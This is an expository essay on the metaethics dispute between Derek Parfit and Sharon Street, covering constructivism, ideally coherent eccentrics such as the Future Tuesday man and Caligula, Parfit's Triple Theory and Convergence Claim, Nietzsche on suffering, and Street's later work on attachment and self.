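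Her third point is that people can be wrong about their own reasons. Sepielli remarks that this needs little argument. Julia Driver, in a chapter of Kirchin's collection, gives an example that fits Street's view well. Mary wants above all to be productive, and she goes to medical school because she thinks medicine is the most productive career open to her. In fact she would achieve more as a foreign-aid worker. Mary sincerely judges that she has most reason to become a doctor, but she has more reason to do aid work, given her values and the facts about the two careers, so her judgment is false even if nobody ever notices.

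Driver then changes the story so that, after some years of study, Mary finds her life empty and realises that she had always wanted work that was meaningful to her more than productivity for its own sake. She seems to discover a reason rather than decide to have one. Driver notes that this kind of experience makes people believe in reasons that don't depend on their desires, but an internalist can say that Mary has discovered something about her own deeper values.

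Constructivism has the odd consequence that a person's mistaken values could help make her other judgments true, because those judgments have to fit all her values, including the mistaken ones. A constructivist can answer that her judgments no longer have to fit a mistaken value once the rest of her values count against it. When two values conflict, the mistaken one is whichever she holds less deeply, and Street accepts that in some cases there will be no answer about which one that is.

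Parfit's distinction between the psychological and the normative senses of "matters" leaves out what Street believes. In her view, we can care about things we have no reason to care about, and fail to care about things we do have reason to care about. So things matter in more than the psychological sense, but whether they matter still depends on what people value.

### Future Tuesdays and Caligula

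Street uses the term "ideally coherent eccentrics" for people whose values are bizarre but perfectly consistent. The most famous example is the man with Future Tuesday Indifference, from Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. He would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday, but when Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would. Parfit thought this preference was clearly irrational, because the fact that a pain will fall on a Tuesday is no reason to care about it less.

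Street argues that our confidence about such people comes from imagining them badly. *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* distinguishes two readings of the case. If the man is indifferent only to future Tuesdays, his preferences change at midnight, so on Monday he has to plot to stop his Tuesday self from cancelling the operation. If he is also indifferent on Tuesdays themselves, he doesn't mind the sensations even while he has them, and it is doubtful that he is in agony. Chappell, in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), objects that the change of preferences at midnight complicates the case, and he argues for a third reading.

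Street's general point is a good one. Any real person who claimed not to care about next Tuesday would almost certainly have other values that conflicted with this, such as wanting to be well enough to work on Wednesday, and we may be responding to those when we call him irrational. But the man at war with himself is still a problem for her. It seems that on Tuesday he can rightly complain that he ignored a reason he had on Monday. Street can say that on Tuesday he has a reason to want the pain to stop, but if his values on Monday really didn't support avoiding it, she can't say that he made a mistake then.

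The consistent Caligula, whom Street takes from Allan Gibbard, is harder to accept because his values make other people suffer. Street grants that he has no reason to stop. She asks us to set aside our sense that denying he has a moral reason to stop is a misuse of words, because the question is what he has reason to do overall. She can also say that his victims have every reason to resist him and the rest of us have strong reasons to lock him up.

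On Street's view, a person's reasons depend on that person's values, but the truth about what those reasons are is the same for everyone. If she is right that Caligula has no reason to stop being cruel, then anyone who says he has one is wrong, including people who hate cruelty. Many people will still find this unsatisfying because they want to say that Caligula himself is getting something wrong. Street could ask what saying so would add, since it wouldn't stop him. But that is a weak objection to Parfit, who never claimed that reasons have to motivate the people who have them.

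### Parfit on constructivism

Parfit rejected Street's constructivism in volume three. His reply to Markovits, published the same year, explains a difficulty he saw in theories of this general kind. Their claim that our reasons depend on our attitudes can mean two different things.

They may mean that counting in favour of an act is the same thing as showing how the act would fulfil some desire. Parfit thinks this can't be true. The Sun's brightness makes the Moon shine, but being bright is not the same as making the Moon shine. Similarly, a fact about desires might make something count in favour of an act, but it couldn't be the same as counting in favour. If it were the same, he says, the theory would tell us only that a fact that shows how an act fulfils a desire shows how the act fulfils a desire.

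They may instead mean that facts about our desires make other facts count in favour of our acts, and that counting in favour is a further, normative fact. Parfit accepts that this is a real claim about reasons, but he thinks it is false because it implies that what agony is like gives us no reason to want to avoid it.

The first horn seems to apply to Street, because she offers an account of what truths about reasons consist in. But it is the weaker horn, because it relies on Parfit's view that a normative claim tells us something substantial only if it ascribes an irreducibly normative property. Many contributors to *Does Anything Really Matter?* reject this view. In a review, Sepielli describes that rejection as the consensus among philosophers and agrees with it, at least as far as it goes. The second horn again depends on the case of agony, about which Street and Parfit simply disagree.

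Driver defends a different kind of Humean constructivism, which she calls substantive. Street starts from each individual's values, while Driver looks for norms that human beings share because of what they are like, for instance because they are capable of sympathy. These norms are contingent, since we might have been different, but she argues that this doesn't make them arbitrary in any way that should worry us. Her version might give a human Caligula a reason to stop, but perhaps not a Martian with the same values.

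Parfit agreed with Driver that *On What Matters* had not adequately discussed views like hers. He said he had not tried to discuss them, partly because he knew too little about them. This admission concerns Driver's view, not Street's, but it weakens his claim that the only alternative to irreducibly normative truths is nihilism or something close to it, because he had not examined one of the more promising positions in between.

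### Between realism and nihilism

Larry Temkin thinks there are many such positions. In his contribution to Singer's collection, as Sepielli reports, he argues that values could range from the very robust ones Parfit believed in to ones so pale that accepting them hardly differs from nihilism. Values that depend on minds, or that hold for some beings and not for others, might fall anywhere in between. Sepielli suggests that "robust" here refers to whatever we want when we want values to be objective. People have wanted, among other things, a standard that the powerful can't change to suit themselves. Street's view provides this only in part, because a tyrant can't make his cruelty right by decree if his other values count against it, but they might not.

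Temkin asks in the title of his essay whether Parfit had wasted his life. Parfit himself had written that if there were no irreducibly normative truths, he and some other philosophers would have wasted much of their lives looking for them. In *What Matters about Meta-Ethics?*, Schroeder argues that Parfit's life would not have been wasted. He admits that it is bold to tell someone he is wrong about what makes his own life worthwhile, but thinks it less bold than Parfit's habit of telling other philosophers that they don't believe their own theories. Parfit had said this about Schroeder because Schroeder took the apparent counterexamples to his own view seriously.

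Schroeder thinks that normative truths reduce to natural ones, but he would give up this view if it turned out to mean that nothing really matters. These priorities seem sensible, because we are surer that it matters whether children starve than we are of any theory about what mattering is. A theory that implies it doesn't matter is probably a bad theory. Parfit could agree and say that this is why he rejects Street's theory. But Street denies that her theory has this result for anyone who cares about children, and she can appeal to the same priorities.

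On Street's theory, Parfit's reasons depended on his own values. If he most deeply valued finding truths that hold whatever anyone values, her theory implies that much of his work failed by the standard those values set. But he also cared about what makes someone the same person over time and what we owe to future generations, and his work on those questions could succeed whether or not realism is true.

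Joe Carlsmith argues that most of us don't really believe that nothing matters unless realism is true. In his 2022 essay "Against the Normative Realist's Wager", he imagines a fairy who offers a deal. If realism is true, she will give you some money, and if it is false, she will burn you and your family alive. Someone who held that belief should accept, however unlikely they think realism is, because they could gain something that matters and couldn't lose anything that does. Hardly anyone would accept. Parfit could reply that this shows only that we would go on caring, which he never denied. But the example is still a good answer to despair, because someone who would refuse the deal already cares about their family whether or not realism is true, and learning that it is false need not change that.

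Parfit and Street therefore disagree partly about words. If "really matters" means "gives everyone a reason to care, whatever they value", Street agrees that nothing really matters, which is why she titled her reply "Nothing 'Really' Matters, but That's Not What Matters". Even if Parfit let her use "matters" for what follows from a person's own values, they would still disagree about whether a person whose values give no weight to next week's agony has a reason to prevent it.

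## Why did Parfit need agreement, and is it likely?

Parfit looked for agreement in three places. In volume one of *On What Matters*, he argued that the best versions of three rival moral theories condemn the same acts. In volume two, he predicted that people thinking in ideal conditions would nearly all hold similar normative beliefs. Delon (2018), in *Le problème de la souffrance chez Nietzsche et Parfit*, treats these two kinds of agreement as the pillars of Parfit's project. In volume three, Parfit also tried to show that some philosophers who seemed to reject his account of normative truths had come to accept most of it. His reply to Street depends mainly on the prediction about ideal conditions, because without it he couldn't defend his view of how we know normative truths.

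### Joining the three moral theories

Parfit argues that Kantians, contractualists and rule consequentialists ask different questions that have the same answer. On Parfit's reading, Kantians ask which principles everyone could rationally will everyone to accept. Contractualists such as T. M. Scanlon ask which principles nobody could reasonably reject. Rule consequentialists ask which principles would make things go best if everyone accepted them.

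1. What people could rationally will depends on what they have reason to want.
2. Everyone has strong impartial reasons to will the principles that would make things go best.
3. Some people would lose out under those principles, but their personal reasons against them would never be decisive. Parfit thinks, for example, that someone could rationally give up her life to save several strangers.
4. No other principles pass this test, because any alternative would make things go worse and would give somebody decisive reasons not to will it.
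5. So the best Kantian principles are the rule consequentialist ones. Since someone has a stronger objection to every alternative, nobody could reasonably reject them either.

He called the result the Triple Theory and said that its supporters had been "climbing the mountain on different sides". Nebel (2012) raises a problem for the consequentialist part. Parfit thinks that fundamental normative truths hold in every possible world. But in a world where moral beliefs never motivated anyone, it would do no more good for everyone to accept a good principle than a bad one.

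Even a flawless version of this argument would not answer Street, because the second step assumes that everyone, whatever they value, has impartial reasons, and she denies that. On her view, a consistent Caligula has no reason to will principles that would make things go best for his victims, so he couldn't rationally will them.

The theories could also agree about which acts are wrong but disagree about why. *Parfit, Convergence, and Underdetermination* argues that such agreement can support antirealism instead. If three explanations fit the same moral verdicts, we can't use the verdicts to determine which explanation is true, and someone might doubt that there is a fact about which one is.

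### The Convergence Claim

Parfit's Convergence Claim is that nearly all of us would have sufficiently similar normative beliefs in ideal conditions. In these conditions, we would know all the relevant non-normative facts, use the same normative concepts, understand and carefully reflect on the relevant arguments, and be free from distorting influences. Janaway, in *Attitudes to suffering*, points out that this is an empirical prediction and that Parfit sometimes leaves out "nearly all". Without that qualification, a single dissenter could refute the claim.

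Parfit needs the prediction because he thinks we can't perceive normative truths, infer them from scientific evidence or derive them from the meanings of words. We have to recognise them by thinking about them. If two people add up a restaurant bill with equal care and get different totals, each has some reason to doubt her own, though they can settle the matter by adding it up again. If people as able as Parfit went on disagreeing with him about what matters, and nobody could find a mistake on either side, he would have to believe that he could recognise normative truths and they couldn't. In a passage that Chappell quotes, Parfit asks, "How could we be so special?" He thought we couldn't then rationally believe that we had this ability.

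Existing disagreements don't refute the claim, since nobody yet thinks in ideal conditions. *Derek Parfit, On What Matters. Vol. 2. Ch 34, “Agreement” (2013)*, a student's outline of the chapter, lists Parfit's explanations for these disagreements. People have conflicting factual and religious beliefs, and their own interests bias them. They may share a principle but apply it differently, as when one society practises monogamy and another polygamy. Some disputes, such as those over the status of embryos, concern borderline cases. Other questions may have no definite answer. Parfit suggests that if we give only a modest part of our income to the poor, it may be neither true that we are acting wrongly nor true that we aren't.

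Each explanation is plausible for some disputes, but with so many available, it is hard to say what disagreement would count against the claim. Parfit partly avoids this problem by choosing the belief that suffering is in itself bad for the sufferer, which he thinks is not vague and which we already largely agree on.

### Are the conditions neutral?

If a distorting influence were anything that leads people to false normative beliefs, the Convergence Claim would be trivial, because people free from all such influences would agree by all being right. Parfit therefore needs distortions that we can detect without first deciding who is right. Self-interest is a good example, because we can see, before we settle whether slavery is wrong, that a slave owner profits from believing in it. In the outline, the student questions another of Parfit's examples, commitment to one's existing beliefs, since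 people can cling to true beliefs as well as false ones.

Parfit's treatment of earlier philosophers shows how hard it is to apply the test fairly. The Stoics denied that pain is bad, and some theists held that everything real is good because God created it. Parfit attributes such denials to distortion. He says that Kant and W. D. Ross, who also seemed to deny that one's own pain is bad, were only using "bad" in other senses. He may be right about all of them, but we would have to look just as hard for distortions among people who agree with him. Parfit feared that he would have wasted much of his life if there were no irreducibly normative truths, which gave him as clear a motive for believing in them as any he found in his opponents.

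The requirement that everyone use the same normative concepts could also exclude too many people. Parfit argued that Bernard Williams didn't have the concept of a normative reason, and so wasn't really contradicting him about reasons. He can't say this so easily about Street, who treats her view as a substantive claim about which facts are reasons.

So we can state the conditions without assuming which beliefs are right, but it is much harder to decide whether a particular dissenter meets them without relying on our own view.

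### Imaginary and actual dissenters

Street's ideally coherent eccentrics could meet all the conditions and still disagree with us. Caligula, for example, might know every relevant fact, follow every argument and have no motive for deceiving himself. Parfit replies that even if we might have lacked an ability, that is no reason to doubt that we have it. Human beings might have been blind, but this gives us no reason to distrust our eyes. His claim is about people who actually exist, and he thinks that few if any of them are like Caligula.

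Chappell thinks this distinction between actual and possible people can't support what Parfit wants it to. He grants that actual disagreement is sometimes important. If your thermometer gives a different reading from mine, mine may be faulty, but an imaginary thermometer's reading is no evidence of a fault. Similarly, when someone who usually reasons well disagrees with me, I have evidence that I have made a mistake.

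But the Convergence Claim is about people who have made no mistakes of reasoning. If two such people disagree because they started from different values, neither can treat the disagreement as evidence of a mistake. It only shows each of them a coherent alternative that she can't refute without relying on her own values, and she could learn that by imagining the other person. Chappell concludes that if an imagined Caligula doesn't threaten our moral knowledge, a real one wouldn't either.

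In volume three, Parfit answered that the mere possibility of such disagreement would be a much weaker challenge than deep actual disagreement in ideal conditions. He gave little argument for this. The best argument available to him is that actual disagreement is evidence about whether a method we share is reliable. If human beings who carefully reflected on what seemed self-evident often reached opposite conclusions, careful human reflection would not be a reliable route to the truth. Chappell replies that we should not treat everyone's reflection as the same method, because people who start out thinking that pain is bad use a different and better method than people who start out thinking it is good.

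That reply is consistent, but anyone could use it, including people who think pain is good. Chappell is right about the imaginary case in which both sides know they have reasoned perfectly. In practice nobody knows this, so disagreement from a careful person is still some evidence that we have made a mistake. Parfit therefore had reason to worry about real dissenters, and Friedrich Nietzsche worried him most.

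### Nietzsche on suffering

Parfit considered Nietzsche the most influential and admired moral philosopher of the last two centuries. Nietzsche praised suffering and mocked those who wanted to abolish it. In volume two, Parfit argued that Nietzsche didn't really disagree with the rest of us. He thought that Nietzsche had tried to believe everything was good because he needed to come to terms with his own great suffering. Parfit added that Nietzsche contradicted himself and that some of his remarks were not sane.

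Huddleston (2017) discussed this reading in *Nietzsche and the hope of normative convergence*, published in Singer's collection. Parfit replied in *Nietzsche's Mountain*, a chapter of volume three, where he maintained that Nietzsche, for most of his life, neither believed that suffering was good nor denied that it was bad in itself.

Janaway argues that the disagreement is real. Doubts about Nietzsche's sanity concern his last works, and he had set out his view of suffering years earlier, in *The Gay Science* and *Beyond Good and Evil*. He published for sixteen years, so it is not surprising that he sometimes changed his mind. In *The Gay Science*, Nietzsche complains that compassionate people hurry to remove someone's suffering without knowing what part it plays in that person's life. A misfortune may heal an old wound, create new needs or allow someone to leave a period of life behind.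 Janaway compares this with later psychological research on growth after trauma. He also quotes Kay Redfield Jamison, a professor of psychiatry, who thought she would choose to have her bipolar disorder because it had made her feel things more deeply.

Parfit could accept all these examples. Painful surgery can save a life, but its pain is still bad. Jamison could be glad of what her illness gave her and still think that the suffering was bad in itself. But on Janaway's reading, Nietzsche thought that suffering as such has no fixed value, not that it is a bad means to a good end. On this reading, we have reason to want suffering that we can make meaningful through growth, and reason not to want suffering that remains meaningless.

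This position is coherent and hard to trace to a factual error or a lapse in reasoning. It may not conflict with Parfit's favourite example, though, because, as Janaway notes, Nietzsche needn't have thought that the agony of grasping a red-hot iron is crucial to a good life. One dissenter also can't refute a prediction about nearly all of us. Parfit would have a bigger problem if many careful readers came to share Nietzsche's view, and Janaway's case makes that easier to imagine.

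### Agreement from a common cause

Street could accept that the Convergence Claim is true. Because human beings share an evolutionary history, she would expect them to start from similar values and end up with similar ones after careful thought. In the same way, ten thermometers from the same faulty batch may all show the same wrong temperature. Their agreement on a reading would be good evidence of the temperature only if they might not have agreed on it had the temperature been different.

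Nietzsche had a cultural version of this worry. He wrote that the English thought they knew good and evil by intuition because they had forgotten how much their morality owed to Christianity. Parfit quickly dismissed such claims, saying that we can learn very little about morality's present value from its origins. But the origins of a moral belief do affect how much we can learn from agreement about it. If a thousand people all absorbed a belief from one source, their agreement doesn't give us a thousand independent pieces of evidence.

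Even agreement with intelligent aliens would be hard to interpret because, as Chappell says, we might expect sympathy to evolve in any species whose members gain greatly from cooperating. Street would find it harder to explain if aliens that had evolved very differently still came to share our values. As things stand, widespread agreement in ideal conditions would do little to show that Parfit's theory is true, though widespread disagreement would seriously damage it.

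### Railton, Gibbard and Street

By the time he wrote volume three, Parfit was "deeply worried" about disagreeing with people who seemed as likely as he was to be right. Larry Temkin had persuaded him to look for what was valuable in rival views, and Parfit concentrated on those of Peter Railton and Allan Gibbard.

Railton, a naturalist, thinks that normative properties are natural properties. Parfit suggested that we can also use "property" in a thinner sense, in which being right and minimising suffering would be different properties even if they always went together, because their descriptions differ. Railton had no objection, provided that nobody took these extra properties to be further parts of reality. Gibbard, an expressivist, explains normative judgments by describing the states of mind they express. He suggested that when Parfit speaks of a normative property in the thin sense,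 he may mean what Gibbard would call the concept of a property. If so, they had little left to disagree about. Parfit concluded that he and Gibbard now accepted each other's main claims.

According to Constantine Sandis, who reviewed the volume, Parfit took great hope from these results. The publisher's description, reproduced by Schweitzer Online, goes further and says that the convergence supports the truth of the theories involved. That seems too strong, because Railton and Gibbard accepted some of Parfit's words on interpretations that required little change to their own views, and many other philosophers still reject all three theories.

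A sympathetic reviewer of the book thought Parfit should have clarified Non-Realist Cognitivism before comparing it with anything else. Readers have since developed the theory in two ways, and neither Railton nor Gibbard relied on either version, so it is hard to tell whether the two men came to share Parfit's theory or only a way of speaking. This is a good objection, because on Gibbard's interpretation Parfit's normative properties exist only as ways of thinking, which is close to what many of his opponents already believed.

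Parfit reached no similar agreement with Street. A thinner sense of "property" would not have helped, because they would still have disagreed about the person who is indifferent to next week's agony. By Parfit's own standard, her disagreement should have lowered his confidence unless he could find a fault in her thinking.

### Street's later work

Street has since looked for a stronger form of ethical objectivity that doesn't require attitude-independent truths. Her 2016 paper "Constructivism in Ethics and the Problem of Attachment and Loss" starts from the fact that anyone who values something can lose it. She suggests that this creates a problem for everyone, whatever they value, and that the best solution may involve taking up an ethical point of view. If so, people with very different values would each have reason, by their own standards, to move towards a shared ethics. She returned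 to the subject in "Agency and Vulnerability", a keynote address at the 2018 annual conference of the Northwestern University Society for the Theory and Ethics of Politics.

Street's public talk at Bates College on Thursday 28 March (a date that fits either 2019 or 2024) gives a clearer idea of the solution. *The Bates Student's Street Explains the Difference Between “Me” and “Not Me”* reports her example of Victoria, a hiker with a broken leg. Karyn wants to help Victoria, Serena walks away, and Sadie enjoys Victoria's pain and wants to make it worse. A realist would say that Serena and Sadie fail to see a truth about how they should live. Street suggests that they may be mistaken about where they themselves are.

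Street borrows a case from the philosopher John Perry, in which a shopper follows a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the person making the mess, and then realises that his own bag is leaking. He immediately wants to clean up the mess, although he has learned only that he is the person he was looking for. Street draws on Buddhist and other meditative traditions to suggest that Sadie could make a similar discovery. From what Street calls the standpoint of pure awareness, Sadie's body, thoughts and pains are objects of attention, and what remains is awareness, which is just as present in Victoria. Sadie would then recognise herself in Victoria, whom she wanted to hurt.

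This would bring Street closer to Parfit's moral conclusions, and it has something in common with his argument in *Reasons and Persons* that the divisions between people are less deep than we suppose, a view he thought the Buddha would have shared. But Street gets there without accepting any truths about value that hold regardless of what people care about. The shopper changes his behaviour because he already objects to the mess. In the same way, Sadie would stop hurting Victoria only if she minded being hurt herself, and Parfit's man who is indifferent to his own agony might not. It is also a large step from saying that awareness is present in both women to saying that Sadie is in both of them, since both could be aware without being the same subject.
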